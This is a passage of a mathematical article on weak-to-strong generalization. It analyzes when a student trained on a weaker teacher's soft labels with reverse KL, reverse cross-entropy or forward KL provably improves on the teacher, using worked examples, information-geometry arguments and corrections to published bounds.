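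We can obtain a milder constant for the first term with the general inequality. Let f be the member of the class closest to the truth. The inequality holds for f, and rearranging it gives Σ fᵢ log(sᵢ/wᵢ) ≥ KL(s‖w) on average. The gain is the same sum with gᵢ in place of fᵢ. Replacing one by the other changes the sum by at most the total difference between f and g times the largest possible value of |log(sᵢ/wᵢ)|. By Pinsker's inequality, the total difference is at most √(2ε) on average. The logarithm is at most log(1/γ). Hence

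gain ≥ KL(s‖w) − √(2ε) log(1/γ).

For γ = 0.001, the factor multiplying √(2ε) falls from 1,000 to 6.9, and the error term in the example above falls from 14 to 0.10. In the third row of the table, where the smallest probability in use is 0.2, the new term is 0.18 and the actual shortfall is 0.035, so the bound is still loose by a factor of five.

This version limits only the student's and the teacher's probabilities, so it also covers tasks whose correct answers are certain. On such a task, a student can give the correct answer a probability of at most 1 − γ, so the smallest possible ε is about γ. The error term is then about 0.31 for γ = 0.001 and 0.02 for γ = 0.000001.

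### The linearity of reverse cross-entropy

Yao and colleagues also train students with reverse cross-entropy,

CE(s, w) = −Σ sᵢ log wᵢ = KL(s‖w) + H(s).

Reverse cross-entropy is the sum of reverse KL and the student's entropy, so minimizing it also penalizes the student's uncertainty.

The formula for reverse cross-entropy contains no logarithm of the student's probabilities s, so for fixed teacher labels the loss is linear in s. On a closed and bounded convex class, a linear function reaches its minimum at an extreme point, a member that is not an average of two other members. Other members can tie with it. A student that could output any probabilities would put all its probability on the label to which the teacher gives the highest probability, which amounts to training on hard labels.

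In Example A, the average reverse cross-entropy of a constant student is 1.151 − 0.693s. This falls as s rises, so the student outputs the largest constant available. If the class consists of the constants from 0.001 to 0.999, the student outputs 0.999, whereas the student trained on reverse KL outputs 2/3. Reverse KL equals reverse cross-entropy minus the entropy H(s). The slope of the entropy is infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, which keeps the reverse-KL student away from both ends.

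The coefficient 0.693 is the teacher's average log-odds, and its sign alone determines whether the student's output goes to the top or bottom of its range. If a teacher outputs 0.50 and 0.51, the average log-odds are slightly positive, and a student trained on reverse cross-entropy outputs 0.999. If the second label drops to 0.49, the student outputs 0.001 instead. The same change moves a student trained on reverse KL only from 0.505 to 0.495.

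Linearity is also useful because each input affects the loss in proportion to the teacher's log-odds on it, so a label of 0.5 has no influence. In Example A, the entire slope comes from the second input. Under standard cross-entropy, a label of 0.5 would pull the student toward 0.5. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that reverse cross-entropy is less sensitive than standard cross-entropy to the teacher's uncertainty. Their analysis also suggests that lowering the entropy of the student's predictions can help weak-to-strong generalization, and students in their experiments consistently improved when training included reverse cross-entropy.

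### A bound for reverse cross-entropy that fails

The preprint of Yao and colleagues contains a guarantee for reverse cross-entropy as well. According to its Corollary 2, a student that minimizes CE(s, w) over a convex, realizable class with k possible labels satisfies

CE(g, s) ≤ ½(CE(g, w) − KL(s‖w)) + log k.

Example A shows that this is false. The constants from 0.001 to 0.999 form a convex class that contains the true value 0.7, and the student that outputs 0.999 is the exact minimizer. The teacher's cross-entropy CE(g, w) is 0.666 and the misfit KL(s‖w) is 0.451. With two classes, log k is 0.693, so the bound is ½(0.666 − 0.451) + 0.693 = 0.80. The student's cross-entropy is 2.07, because 30% of the true labels are "no" and the student gives "no" a probability of only 0.001.

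The size of the violation depends on how close to certainty the class lets the student go.

| Largest constant allowed | Student's cross-entropy, CE(g, s) | Bound from Corollary 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 | 0.82 |
| 0.999 | 2.07 | 0.80 |
| 0.9999 | 2.76 | 0.80 |

As the limit approaches 1, the student's cross-entropy goes to infinity while the bound levels off just below 0.80. In every row the student also has a higher cross-entropy than its teacher, so no inequality that guarantees a gain in cross-entropy could hold here. The student still gives the best possible answers, since "yes" is the more likely label on both inputs, and only its confidence is wrong.

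The error in the proof is a sign. The appendix repeats the small-step argument with the entropy term included. As the student starts to move toward the truth, the KL part of the loss changes at the rate Σ (gᵢ − sᵢ) log(sᵢ/wᵢ), and the entropy part changes at the rate −Σ (gᵢ − sᵢ) log sᵢ. When we add the two rates, the terms in log sᵢ cancel. What remains is −Σ (gᵢ − sᵢ) log wᵢ, and since the student is at a minimum, this cannot be negative. Written in cross-entropies, the condition is

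CE(s, w) ≤ CE(g, w).

In the preprint, the entropy difference has the opposite sign. The terms in log sᵢ then add up instead of cancelling, which puts 2CE(g, s) into the inequality. Dividing by 2 gives the factor ½ in the corollary and a remainder of ½H(s), which is less than log k. Example A confirms the sign error. At 0.999, the KL part changes at a rate of −1.86 and the entropy part at +2.07, for a total of +0.21, as required at the minimum. With the sign reversed, the total is −3.92.

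The corrected inequality means only that the student's training loss is no higher than the truth's would be. This holds for any minimizer over a class that contains the truth, and it does not bound CE(g, s). In Example A, the inequality holds (0.459 ≤ 0.666) even though the student's cross-entropy to the truth is three times its teacher's.

The mistake does not affect Theorem 2, which involves no entropy term. In the abstract of the ACL proceedings version, Yao and colleagues claim the guarantee only for reverse KL and support reverse cross-entropy with experiments.

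## Training with standard cross-entropy on a convex class

The student usually minimizes standard cross-entropy on the teacher's soft labels, which is the same as minimizing forward KL, KL(w‖s). The student is then the second argument of the training loss, so the general Bregman inequality no longer applies. If the class still meets that inequality's two assumptions, that it is convex in probabilities and contains the truth, the student cannot have a higher cross-entropy than its teacher, but its gain can be smaller than the misfit. The set of all weighted averages of fixed classifiers is convex in probabilities, whereas a class of heads that are linear in log-odds generally is not.

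### Gain smaller than misfit

The direct analogue of the reverse-KL theorem, gain ≥ KL(w‖s), fails in Example A. The constant that minimizes forward KL is the mean of the teacher's outputs, so the student outputs 0.65, as it does under squared loss. The teacher's KL error is 0.0552 and the student's is 0.0056, so the gain is 0.0496. The misfit KL(w‖s) is 0.0472 on the first input and 0.0542 on the second, for an average of 0.0507, which exceeds the gain by 0.0011. Measuring the misfit in the other direction makes the shortfall larger, because KL(s‖w) is 0.0533.

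Whether there is a shortfall depends on the true constant, which has no influence on training.

| True constant | Gain with forward KL | Misfit KL(w‖s) | Gain with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0644 | 0.0507 | 0.0527 |
| 0.6 | 0.0570 | 0.0507 | 0.0527 |
| 0.7 | 0.0496 | 0.0507 | 0.0527 |
| 0.9 | 0.0348 | 0.0507 | 0.0527 |

Forward KL gives a larger gain than reverse KL when the true constant is below about 0.66, and a smaller gain when it is above.

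The shortfall in Example A is small, but in other cases the gain is zero even though the misfit is positive. Consider a task with three classes in which the first class is always correct. The teacher outputs (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) on one input and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) on the other, and the student can output any constant distribution. Under forward KL, the student averages the two and outputs (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). This removes the teacher's inconsistency about the wrong classes but leaves the probability of the correct class at 0.5. The gain is therefore zero, while the misfit KL(w‖s) is 0.096, so no inequality of the form gain ≥ c · KL(w‖s) with c > 0 can hold in general.

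Reverse KL does better here. Its student takes geometric means, which are 0.5 for the correct class and 0.2 for each wrong one, and rescales them to sum to 1, giving (0.556, 0.222, 0.222). The gain and the misfit KL(s‖w) are both 0.105. The geometric mean lowers the probabilities of the wrong classes because the teacher is inconsistent about them, and rescaling gives part of the lost probability to the correct class.

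### Where the reverse-KL proof breaks down

In an appendix, Yao and colleagues examine whether their small-step proof extends to forward KL. With the student in second place, the three-point identity becomes

KL(w‖g) = KL(s‖g) + KL(w‖s) + Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ) log(sᵢ/gᵢ),

averaged over inputs. The proof would need the last term to be non-negative.

For reverse KL, the corresponding term is Σ (gᵢ − sᵢ) log(sᵢ/wᵢ), which is linear in the truth g. Replacing g with a point a small fraction t of the way from s to g therefore multiplies the term by t and keeps its sign. The optimality of s determines the sign for small t, so the full term has the same sign. For forward KL, the truth is inside the logarithm, so the small-step term, Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ) log(sᵢ/(sᵢ + t(gᵢ − sᵢ))), is not t times the full term, and the two can have different signs. Yao and colleagues conclude that a proof for forward KL may need a further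 assumption.

But the small-step term contains information they don't use. If we divide it by t and let t go to zero, we get 1 − Σ wᵢgᵢ/sᵢ. This is non-negative by optimality, which is enough to prove a guarantee of a different form.

### A guarantee weighted by the truth

We can derive the condition directly from the training loss, which is −Σ wᵢ log sᵢ averaged over inputs. Convexity and realizability put the path from s to g in the class. At the start of the path, the loss changes at the rate −Σ wᵢ(gᵢ − sᵢ)/sᵢ, and since s is the minimizer, this rate cannot be negative. The terms wᵢsᵢ/sᵢ add up to 1, so

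Σ wᵢgᵢ/sᵢ ≤ 1 on average.

To illustrate the inequality, suppose a bookmaker sets odds by the student's probabilities, so that one unit staked on class i returns 1/sᵢ if class i occurs. A gambler divides one unit among the classes according to the teacher's probabilities, and so receives wᵢ/sᵢ if class i occurs. If the labels are drawn from the true distribution, the gambler makes no profit on average, however accurate the teacher is.

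Now write rᵢ for the ratio wᵢ/sᵢ. The gain is Σ gᵢ log(sᵢ/wᵢ), or −Σ gᵢ log rᵢ. Adding and subtracting Σ gᵢrᵢ − 1 gives

gain = Σ gᵢ(rᵢ − 1 − log rᵢ) + (1 − Σ gᵢrᵢ).

By the first-order condition, the last bracket is not negative on average. Therefore

gain ≥ Σ gᵢ(wᵢ/sᵢ − 1 − log(wᵢ/sᵢ)) ≥ 0.

The second inequality holds because r − 1 is never less than log r. Each term in the sum is the Itakura–Saito divergence of the teacher's probability from the student's for one class, weighted by the true probability of that class. We call the sum the truth-weighted misfit. It is positive unless teacher and student agree on every class that can occur.

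For Example A with a true constant of 0.7, the calculation is as follows.

| Input and class | w/s | w/s − 1 − log(w/s) | Weight g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, "yes" | 0.769 | 0.0316 | 0.7 |
| Input 1, "no" | 1.429 | 0.0719 | 0.3 |
| Input 2, "yes" | 1.231 | 0.0231 | 0.7 |
| Input 2, "no" | 0.571 | 0.1310 | 0.3 |

The weighted sums for the two inputs are 0.0437 and 0.0555. Their average, 0.0496, equals the gain because the constants form an affine class and the first-order condition holds with equality. If the student can output only constants of at least 0.68, it outputs 0.68, and the gain is 0.0543 while the truth-weighted misfit is 0.0515. In the three-class example, the teacher and student give the same probability to the only class that occurs, so the truth-weighted misfit and the gain are both zero.

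### The lemma in statistics

The first-order condition is an established lemma. In statistics, the reverse information projection of w is the distribution s in a convex set that minimizes KL(w‖s). *Information Theory for Expectation Measures* (2025) describes it as a generalization of the maximum likelihood estimate. The word "reverse" is confusing here because machine-learning researchers call the same loss forward KL.

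*Reverse Information Projections and Optimal E-statistics* (Lardy, Grünwald and Harremoës, 2023) restates the lemma as part of a 1999 theorem by Li. If P̂ is the projection of a distribution P onto a convex class, the likelihood ratio of P to P̂ averages at most 1 under every member of the class. For weak-to-strong training, let P be the joint distribution of inputs and teacher labels, and P̂ that of inputs and student labels. The likelihood ratio is then w/s, and averaging it under the truth gives the first-order condition. Li's theorem also covers classes that contain no exact minimizer, as long as the infimum of the divergence is finite. Predictions whose training loss approaches its infimum then approach a limit that satisfies the same inequality.

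Lardy and colleagues use the ratio to test hypotheses. Its average is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis, so a large observed value is evidence against the whole hypothesis. The convex classes in this literature are typically mixtures, such as the Gaussian mixtures that Li and Barron fitted by maximum likelihood. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) applies Li's theorem to convex classes of conditional distributions of y given x, the form a classifier's predictions take.

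The weaker conclusion that the gain is not negative is older still. It follows from the four-point property of KL, which *Gradient descent with a general cost* (2023) traces to work by Csiszár and Tusnády in 1984. *Multi-marginal Schrödinger Bridges with Iterative Reference Refinement* (2024) restates it from a tutorial by Csiszár and Shields (2004), *Information Theory and Statistics*. If s minimizes KL(w‖s) over a convex class, then

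KL(q‖p) + KL(q‖w) ≥ KL(q‖s)

for every member p of the class and, under a mild finiteness condition, every distribution q. Setting both p and q to the truth leaves KL(g‖w) ≥ KL(g‖s).

None of these works is about weak-to-strong training, and Yao and colleagues do not use the lemma. Under the same two assumptions, forward KL also ensures that the student is at least as good as its teacher, so Yao and colleagues overstate their case when they present the guarantee that the student outperforms its teacher as unique to reverse losses. The losses differ in how much gain they guarantee and whether we can compute it. With reverse KL, the guaranteed gain is the training loss itself. Computing the truth-weighted misfit requires true labels, and anyone who has those can measure the gain directly.

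Without true labels, we can still get a smaller guarantee for forward KL. On each input, the truth-weighted sum is a weighted average, so we can replace it with the smallest value being averaged. In Example A, these smallest values are 0.0316 and 0.0231, which guarantee a gain of at least 0.0274 whatever the true constant is. With two classes, this guarantee is positive whenever student and teacher disagree, because changing one probability changes the other. With three or more classes, it can be zero, as in the example above.

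### Relaxing the assumptions

If the truth lies outside the class, the lemma still holds for the closest member f. Let ε be KL(g‖f) and let γ be the smallest probability that the student or teacher outputs. The argument that gave the milder error term for reverse KL then gives

gain ≥ Σ fᵢ(wᵢ/sᵢ − 1 − log(wᵢ/sᵢ)) − √(2ε) log(1/γ).

The error term is the same as for reverse KL and allows the same kind of failure. If the true probabilities in Example A are 0.62 and 0.78, the forward-KL student is worse than its teacher by 0.006, and the reverse-KL student is worse by 0.003.

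As with reverse KL, finite samples add error only on new inputs. On the training inputs, a student that exactly minimizes its loss has a gain of at least the truth-weighted misfit.

The guarantee is useless with hard labels because it compares the student with a teacher that gives every class but one a probability of zero. If that teacher is ever wrong, its cross-entropy is infinite, so any student that gives every class a nonzero probability has a lower cross-entropy. The guarantee does not compare the student with the original soft teacher.

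### A KL theorem for regression

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had earlier proved KL results for regression. In their setting, a model outputs a positive number for each input, and the outputs over all inputs add up to 1. A whole function is then one probability distribution, and KL compares two functions. With reverse KL, convexity and realizability are enough for the usual inequality. With forward KL, they add the condition

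Σ (s − w)(g/s − 1 − log(g/s)) ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over inputs. Under this condition, KL(s‖g) ≤ KL(w‖g) − KL(w‖s).

The left side of the condition is called a weighted Itakura–Saito divergence, although the weight s − w can be negative. The condition closes the gap in the small-step argument. We can split log(s/g) in the three-point identity into (1 − g/s) and (g/s − 1 − log(g/s)). Optimality determines the sign of the sum containing the first term, and the added condition determines the sign of the sum containing the second term. We cannot check the condition without knowing the ground truth.

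The theorem also measures error with the truth as the second argument of KL. Cross-entropy on true labels corresponds to KL with the truth as the first argument, and the two measures can disagree about whether the student improved. Suppose the student's class consists of all weighted averages of two probability vectors, the truth (0.64, 0.32, 0.04) and (0.16, 0.48, 0.36), and the teacher outputs (0.34, 0.54, 0.12). The forward-KL student is the midpoint of the class, (0.40, 0.40, 0.20), where Σ wg/s equals 1.

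| Measure of error | Teacher | Student | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in second place, KL(·‖g) | 0.199 | 0.223 | −0.024 |
| Truth in first place, KL(g‖·) | 0.193 | 0.165 | 0.028 |

The left side of the extra condition is 0.069 here, so the condition fails and the theorem does not apply. Without this condition, the student can be worse than its teacher when the truth is the second argument of the divergence, but the lemma rules this out when the truth is the first argument.

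Yao and colleagues also adapted Charikar and colleagues' synthetic regression test to both directions of KL and plotted gain against misfit for each task. In some runs, they made the teacher's and student's representations by adding noise to the true representation, with far more noise for the teacher. With reverse KL, the points clustered around the line where gain equals misfit. With forward KL and the truth as the second argument, the points were also generally near that line.

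This is plausible because, when two predictions are close, KL in either direction is approximately half their squared difference divided by the probability. If all three functions are close together, their KL divergences therefore behave like a weighted squared distance, for which the Pythagorean argument holds. The direction of KL matters only when the ratios between predictions are clearly different from 1, so results near the line do not show that the inequality holds for forward KL in general.

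### Bounds without convexity or realizability

Another group of bounds requires neither assumption, nor that the student has minimized anything. In the paper on reverse KL, Yao and colleagues prove that

|gain| ≤ C₁ √misfit, with C₁ = (√2/γ) log(1/γ),

where γ is now the smallest probability that the models or the truth give any class. The misfit can be KL(w‖s) or KL(s‖w). They also prove a tighter limit in one direction, gain ≤ C₂ √misfit with C₂ = √2/γ. They conclude that the training objective itself may limit the gain, which is correct as the misfit approaches zero.

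The constants are too large for the bounds to matter much before that point. At γ = 0.001, C₂ is about 1,414 and C₁ about 9,770. The gain can never exceed the teacher's error, which is at most log(1/γ), or 6.9, and the bound with C₂ is below 6.9 only if the misfit is below 0.000024. In Example A, where the smallest probability is 0.2, the bound is 1.59 and the gain is 0.0496.

We can reduce the constant considerably. KL(w‖s) is a sum over classes of the terms sᵢ(rᵢ log rᵢ − rᵢ + 1), where rᵢ is again wᵢ/sᵢ. None of these terms is negative, so each is at most KL(w‖s). If all the student's and teacher's probabilities are at least γ, each term is also at least ½γ(log rᵢ)². Together these facts limit |log rᵢ| for every class, and averaging over the true labels gives

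|gain| ≤ √(2 · misfit/γ).

Swapping w and s in the argument gives the same bound for KL(s‖w). At γ = 0.001, the constant falls from 1,414 to 45. The bound limits losses as well as gains.

The square root itself is necessary. Suppose the correct class is certain, the teacher gives it a probability of 0.001 and the student gives it 0.002. The misfit KL(w‖s) is 0.0003, but the gain is log 2, or 0.69, more than 2,000 times as large. The new bound is 0.78, while the bound with C₂ is 25.

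Yao and colleagues also try to remove the square root. According to their Corollary 1, if the student is at least as good as its teacher and the misfit KL(w‖s) is at least 2/γ, then the gain is at most KL(w‖s). The misfit can never be that large, because KL(w‖s) is at most log(1/γ), which is always smaller than 1/γ. At γ = 0.001, the misfit would have to reach 2,000 but cannot exceed 6.9. The bound on the gain is also false in general, since the gain in Example A exceeds KL(w‖s) if the true constant is 0.6.

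An experiment by Yao and colleagues in *Capabilities and Limitations* illustrates the risk of fitting the teacher too closely. They trained language models to tell which of two replies people preferred for harmlessness, using the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia models as teachers. When they trained the students for more epochs to reduce the misfit, accuracy fell. The largest student, GPT-2-XL, fell below its teacher's accuracy of 90.95%. The square-root bounds allow this because they limit the difference in both directions. The lemma does not rule it out either, since it concerns cross-entropy, not accuracy, and requires a convex class.

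### Other f-divergences

KL also belongs to another family of divergences, which compare probabilities by their ratio. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence is

D_f(p‖q) = Σ qᵢ f(pᵢ/qᵢ).

*On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the square-root bound to f-divergences, a family that includes both directions of KL, their sum (the Jeffreys divergence), total variation and the Pearson χ² divergence. When error is measured with the model as the first argument and the truth as the second, the errors of the student s and the teacher w differ by at most a constant times √D_f(s‖w). For a student trained on n examples, the bound has additional error terms that shrink like n^(−1/4). The paper states these results in O-notation, without explicit constants, and does not show that the student improves on the teacher.

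They write that this barrier remains unless one adds assumptions, such as convexity. For cross-entropy, Xu and colleagues instead average over random teachers. If we assume convexity and realizability, the outcome depends on the divergence. The Pearson divergence with the student first is Σ (sᵢ − wᵢ)²/wᵢ, a squared distance with weights set by the teacher. Training does not change these weights, so the squared-loss theorem applies, provided we measure the errors with the same weights. In Example A, the student then outputs 0.683, and its gain and misfit are both 0.110. For total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences, the gain cannot exceed the misfit because of the triangle inequality, with or without convexity.

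Yao and colleagues compared these losses with standard cross-entropy as they corrupted a growing share of the teacher's labels. Reverse KL and the Jeffreys divergence, which includes it as a term, consistently did better than cross-entropy. With 10% to 40% of the labels corrupted, the squared Hellinger distance, which compares square roots of probabilities, was the most robust. At 50%, the Pearson divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, still consistently did better than cross-entropy. The square-root bound does not predict this ranking, because it has the same form for every loss in the family.

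## Linear softmax heads

The guarantees so far for reverse KL and standard cross-entropy assume a class that is convex in probabilities. The most common classifiers, linear heads followed by softmax, generally don't form such a class. Their class is convex in log-odds, which gives an exact inequality for standard cross-entropy. But this inequality measures error as KL(s‖g), with the truth g as the second argument, and the cross-entropy that people report can rise while this error falls.

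### Convexity in log-odds

A linear head multiplies the representation by a weight matrix to produce one score per class. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum to give probabilities. The log-odds of one class against another are the difference between their scores, so they are linear in the weights. Averaging the weights of two heads therefore gives another head whose log-odds are the average of theirs.

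Averaging the probabilities of two linear softmax heads usually gives a predictor outside the class. Suppose the representation is a single feature with the value 1 on one input and 3 on another. A head multiplies the feature by a weight a to get the log-odds of "yes", so the log-odds on the second input are always three times those on the first. The head with a = 0 outputs 0.5 on both inputs, and the head with a = 2 outputs 0.881 and 0.998. Their average probabilities are 0.690 and 0.749, with log-odds of 0.80 and 1.09. Since 1.09 is not three times 0.80, no head produces these averages.

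Example A does not have this problem, because a function that is constant in probabilities is also constant in log-odds, so its class is convex on both scales. The same is true for any head whose representation only sorts inputs into groups, with separate free weights for each group.

The two papers on reverse KL disagree about linear heads. Mulgund and Pabbaraju write that a linear head followed by a sigmoid is convex only in the dual space, which here means in log-odds, and they are right for ordinary heads. Yao and colleagues give the class of all linear functions as an example of their convexity assumption and compare it to finetuning the last layer. That class is convex, but its outputs are scores, and their theorem requires positive outputs that add up to 1. In their experiments, a sigmoid converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Their example would work for linear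 functions whose outputs are already valid probabilities on every input, but people don't usually build classifiers this way.

### The inequality for standard cross-entropy

The general Bregman inequality holds for any generator, including the logistic one, which takes log-odds as its inputs. By the dual identity, the arguments swap places when we convert log-odds back into probabilities. The training loss D(s, w) becomes KL(w‖s), which has the same minimizer as standard cross-entropy. The two errors D(g, s) and D(g, w) become KL(s‖g) and KL(w‖g). If the truth is one of the available heads and s minimizes standard cross-entropy on the teacher's soft labels, then

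KL(s‖g) ≤ KL(w‖g) − KL(w‖s).

The same inequality holds with more than two classes. The generator is then the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated log-odds, and its gradient is the softmax function. The inequality is a special case of Mulgund and Pabbaraju's Theorem 4.1, although they use the theorem only for function classes that are convex in probabilities.

We can also prove it directly. By the three-point identity, KL(w‖g) differs from KL(s‖g) + KL(w‖s) by the term Σ (wᵢ − sᵢ) log(sᵢ/gᵢ), averaged over inputs. For a softmax head with unrestricted weights, this term is zero. At the minimum of the training loss, the derivative with respect to every weight is zero, which means that for each class i and each feature h,

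the average of (wᵢ − sᵢ)h over inputs is 0.

The student and the truth are both softmax heads, so log(sᵢ/gᵢ) is a weighted sum of the features plus a term that is the same for every class. That term cancels because the differences wᵢ − sᵢ sum to zero on each input. The rest is a weighted sum of averages that are all zero. The inequality is therefore an equality, and the drop in KL to the truth is exactly the misfit KL(w‖s), whichever softmax head is the true one.

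*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the corresponding equality for a single distribution, with softmax as an example. The teacher's distribution can be arbitrary there too. For a classifier, we apply Dymetman's three-point identity to each input and average the results.

Example A also satisfies the equality. With a true constant of 0.7, the student trained on forward KL outputs 0.65, and its gain in cross-entropy is 0.0011 less than the misfit. With the truth as the second argument of the KL divergence, the teacher's error is 0.0565 and the student's is 0.0058, so the gain is 0.0507, which equals the misfit.

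If the weights are restricted to a convex set, such as all weights up to a given total size, the equality becomes an inequality again, and the drop in KL to the truth can exceed the misfit. Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, so the student it produces is the best head among those whose sum is no larger than its own. The guarantee therefore holds if the true head's sum is no larger than the student's, but it can fail if the penalty has made the student's sum smaller than the true head's.

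### Example B

Example B uses the single-feature head described above. The two inputs are equally likely and have features 1 and 3. The true probability is 0.5 on both, which the head outputs when a = 0, so realizability holds. The teacher is overconfident and outputs 0.80 and 0.93.

For this head, the teacher and student have the same sum of feature times probability at the minimum. The teacher's sum is 1 × 0.80 + 3 × 0.93 = 3.59. The student matches it with weight a ≈ 1.002, which gives outputs of 0.731 and 0.953. The student's first probability is 0.069 lower than the teacher's, and its second is 0.023 higher. The second difference is a third the size of the first because the second feature is three times as large.

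| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's output | 0.800 | 0.930 | |
| Student's output | 0.731 | 0.953 | |
| Teacher's KL to the truth, KL(w‖g) | 0.1927 | 0.4395 | 0.3161 |
| Student's KL to the truth, KL(s‖g) | 0.1113 | 0.5031 | 0.3072 |
| Misfit, KL(w‖s) | 0.0127 | 0.0051 | 0.0089 |
| Teacher's excess cross-entropy, KL(g‖w) | 0.223 | 0.673 | 0.448 |
| Student's excess cross-entropy, KL(g‖s) | 0.121 | 0.858 | 0.489 |

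The average KL to the truth falls by 0.0089, which equals the misfit, as the theorem implies. The excess cross-entropy rises from 0.448 to 0.489, so the student is worse than its teacher by the usual measure. Therefore, no inequality of the form gain ≥ c · misfit with c ≥ 0 holds in general for the cross-entropy of softmax heads, even when the class contains the truth and training reaches the exact minimum.

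The two measures disagree because of the second input. Half of its true labels are "no", but the student lowers the probability of "no" from 0.070 to 0.047. Cross-entropy grows without bound as this probability approaches zero, whereas KL(s‖g) is at most log 2 ≈ 0.693 when the true probability is 0.5.

If we change the true head but keep the teacher and student fixed, the drop in KL to the truth stays the same, while the change in cross-entropy varies.

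| True weight | True probabilities | Drop in KL to the truth | Drop in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 and 0.500 | 0.0089 | −0.0414 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 and 0.818 | 0.0089 | 0.0016 |
| 1 | 0.731 and 0.953 | 0.0089 | 0.0091 |
| 2 | 0.881 and 0.998 | 0.0089 | −0.0103 |

The student improves on its teacher's cross-entropy only if the true weight is between about 0.47 and 1.50, a range around the student's weight of 1.002. This agrees with the earlier observation that the direction of KL matters little when all the predictions are close together, and a gain on one measure is then usually a gain on the other. When predictions are far from the truth, as with a badly overconfident teacher, the guaranteed gain may not be a gain in cross-entropy.

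Restricting the weight can help in this example. If a is capped at 0.8, the student uses that value and outputs 0.690 and 0.917. Its KL to the truth falls by 0.076 to 0.240, which is more than the misfit of 0.016 requires, and its excess cross-entropy falls to 0.336. The theorem guarantees only the first improvement. The second occurs because the cap happens to push the student toward the true weight of 0.

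### Certain labels

A test set with one true label per input is enough to estimate a model's cross-entropy, but not KL(s‖g), which contains the logarithm of the true probabilities g. We would need a good estimate of g to estimate this divergence.

On many tasks the correct answer is certain, so g gives one class a probability of 1 and the others 0. A softmax head with finite weights gives every class a positive probability, so KL(s‖g) is infinite. If the teacher gives any probability to a wrong class, KL(w‖g) is infinite too, and the inequality reduces to ∞ ≤ ∞. Realizability also fails, since no finite weights produce probabilities of exactly 0 and 1. We could make the divergences finite by replacing 0 and 1 with 0.01 and 0.99, but their values would depend heavily on the numbers we picked.

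The condition on the training minimum still holds when each input's label is certain. Suppose the task has two classes, the student's weights are unrestricted, and some linear score is positive on every "yes" input and negative on every "no" input. If each input is weighted by the absolute value of this score, the condition implies that the teacher and the student assign the same weighted average probability to the wrong answer. By this measure, training moves error between inputs but does not reduce the total.

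In Example B, the student has a higher cross-entropy than its teacher whether the correct answer is "no" on both inputs or "yes" on both. If it is "no", the weighted sum of wrong probabilities is 3.59 for both models, and the cross-entropy rises from 2.134 for the teacher to 2.185 for the student. If it is "yes", the cross-entropy rises from 0.148 to 0.181.

### Reversing the loss on a single head

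Switching to reverse KL makes the result worse in Example B, even though it guarantees a gain in cross-entropy for classes that are convex in probabilities. The head that minimizes KL(s‖w) has a ≈ 1.045 and outputs 0.740 and 0.958.

| | Teacher | Student, forward KL | Student, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight a | | 1.002 | 1.045 |
| Outputs | 0.800 and 0.930 | 0.731 and 0.953 | 0.740 and 0.958 |
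| Excess cross-entropy, KL(g‖·) | 0.448 | 0.489 | 0.524 |
| KL to the truth, KL(·‖g) | 0.3161 | 0.3072 | 0.3199 |

The reverse-KL student is worse than its teacher on both measures. Its misfit KL(s‖w) is 0.0089, so the reverse-KL theorem would guarantee a cross-entropy gain of at least that much, but the student's cross-entropy is 0.076 worse than the teacher's.

The proof of that theorem moves the student's predictions a small step toward the truth, in a straight line in probabilities. Moving 2% of the way would take them to 0.735 and 0.949 and reduce the training loss from 0.0089 to 0.0077. But no single head outputs that pair, because a head that outputs 0.735 on the first input must output 0.955 on the second. The student already has the lowest training loss in its class, even though predictions slightly closer to the truth would have a lower loss.

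Reverse KL also pulls the student's confident predictions toward the teacher's less strongly. Each input's contribution to the gradient for the weight is proportional to s(1 − s), the feature, and the gap between the student's and teacher's log-odds. At the reverse-KL solution, s(1 − s) is 0.192 on the first input and only 0.040 on the second, so the pull on the second is weak even though the student's log-odds there are 3.14, well above the teacher's 2.59. The gradient of standard cross-entropy has no such factor because it depends on the difference in probability.

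The same factor makes optimization harder. For a fixed label of 0.8, KL(s‖w) approaches 0.223 as the student's log-odds rise and 1.609 as they fall. A non-constant function that stays bounded along a whole line cannot be convex, so training on reverse KL may stop at a local minimum. Standard cross-entropy, by contrast, is convex in the weights of a linear head. Mulgund and Pabbaraju make this comparison and warn that their reverse objective may be hard to minimize because it is not convex. In Example B the reverse loss has only one minimum, so poor optimization does not explain the result.

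### Two kinds of projection

For the misfit inequality to hold, the direction of the loss has to match the scale on which the class is convex. Information geometry, the study of probability distributions as points in a space, explains why. *Information geometry in optimization, machine learning and statistical inference* (Amari, 2010), a survey of the field, describes each distribution with two coordinate systems, which for KL are the probabilities and the log-odds. A path can be straight in one system and curved in the other, so there are two kinds of straight line. We find the angle between two lines of different kinds from the dot product of a direction in probabilities and a direction in log-odds.

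In the triangle formed by teacher, student and truth, with the right angle at the student, the generalized Pythagorean theorem requires one of the two sides that meet at the student to be a mixture geodesic and the other to be an exponential geodesic.

- With reverse KL, the side from teacher to student is straight in log-odds. The side from student to truth must then be straight in probabilities, and the class must contain it.
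- With forward KL, the side from teacher to student is straight in probabilities, and the class must contain the side from student to truth that is straight in log-odds.

Amari's statement of the theorem swaps the two kinds of line, which does not fit the article's definition of the divergence. We can check the correct assignment against Csiszár's *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (1975). Suppose we minimize KL(P‖R) over all distributions P on a finite set of outcomes for which certain quantities have prescribed averages. If all the probabilities are positive, the solution is R multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of those quantities, then rescaled, so it differs from R by a straight step in log-odds.

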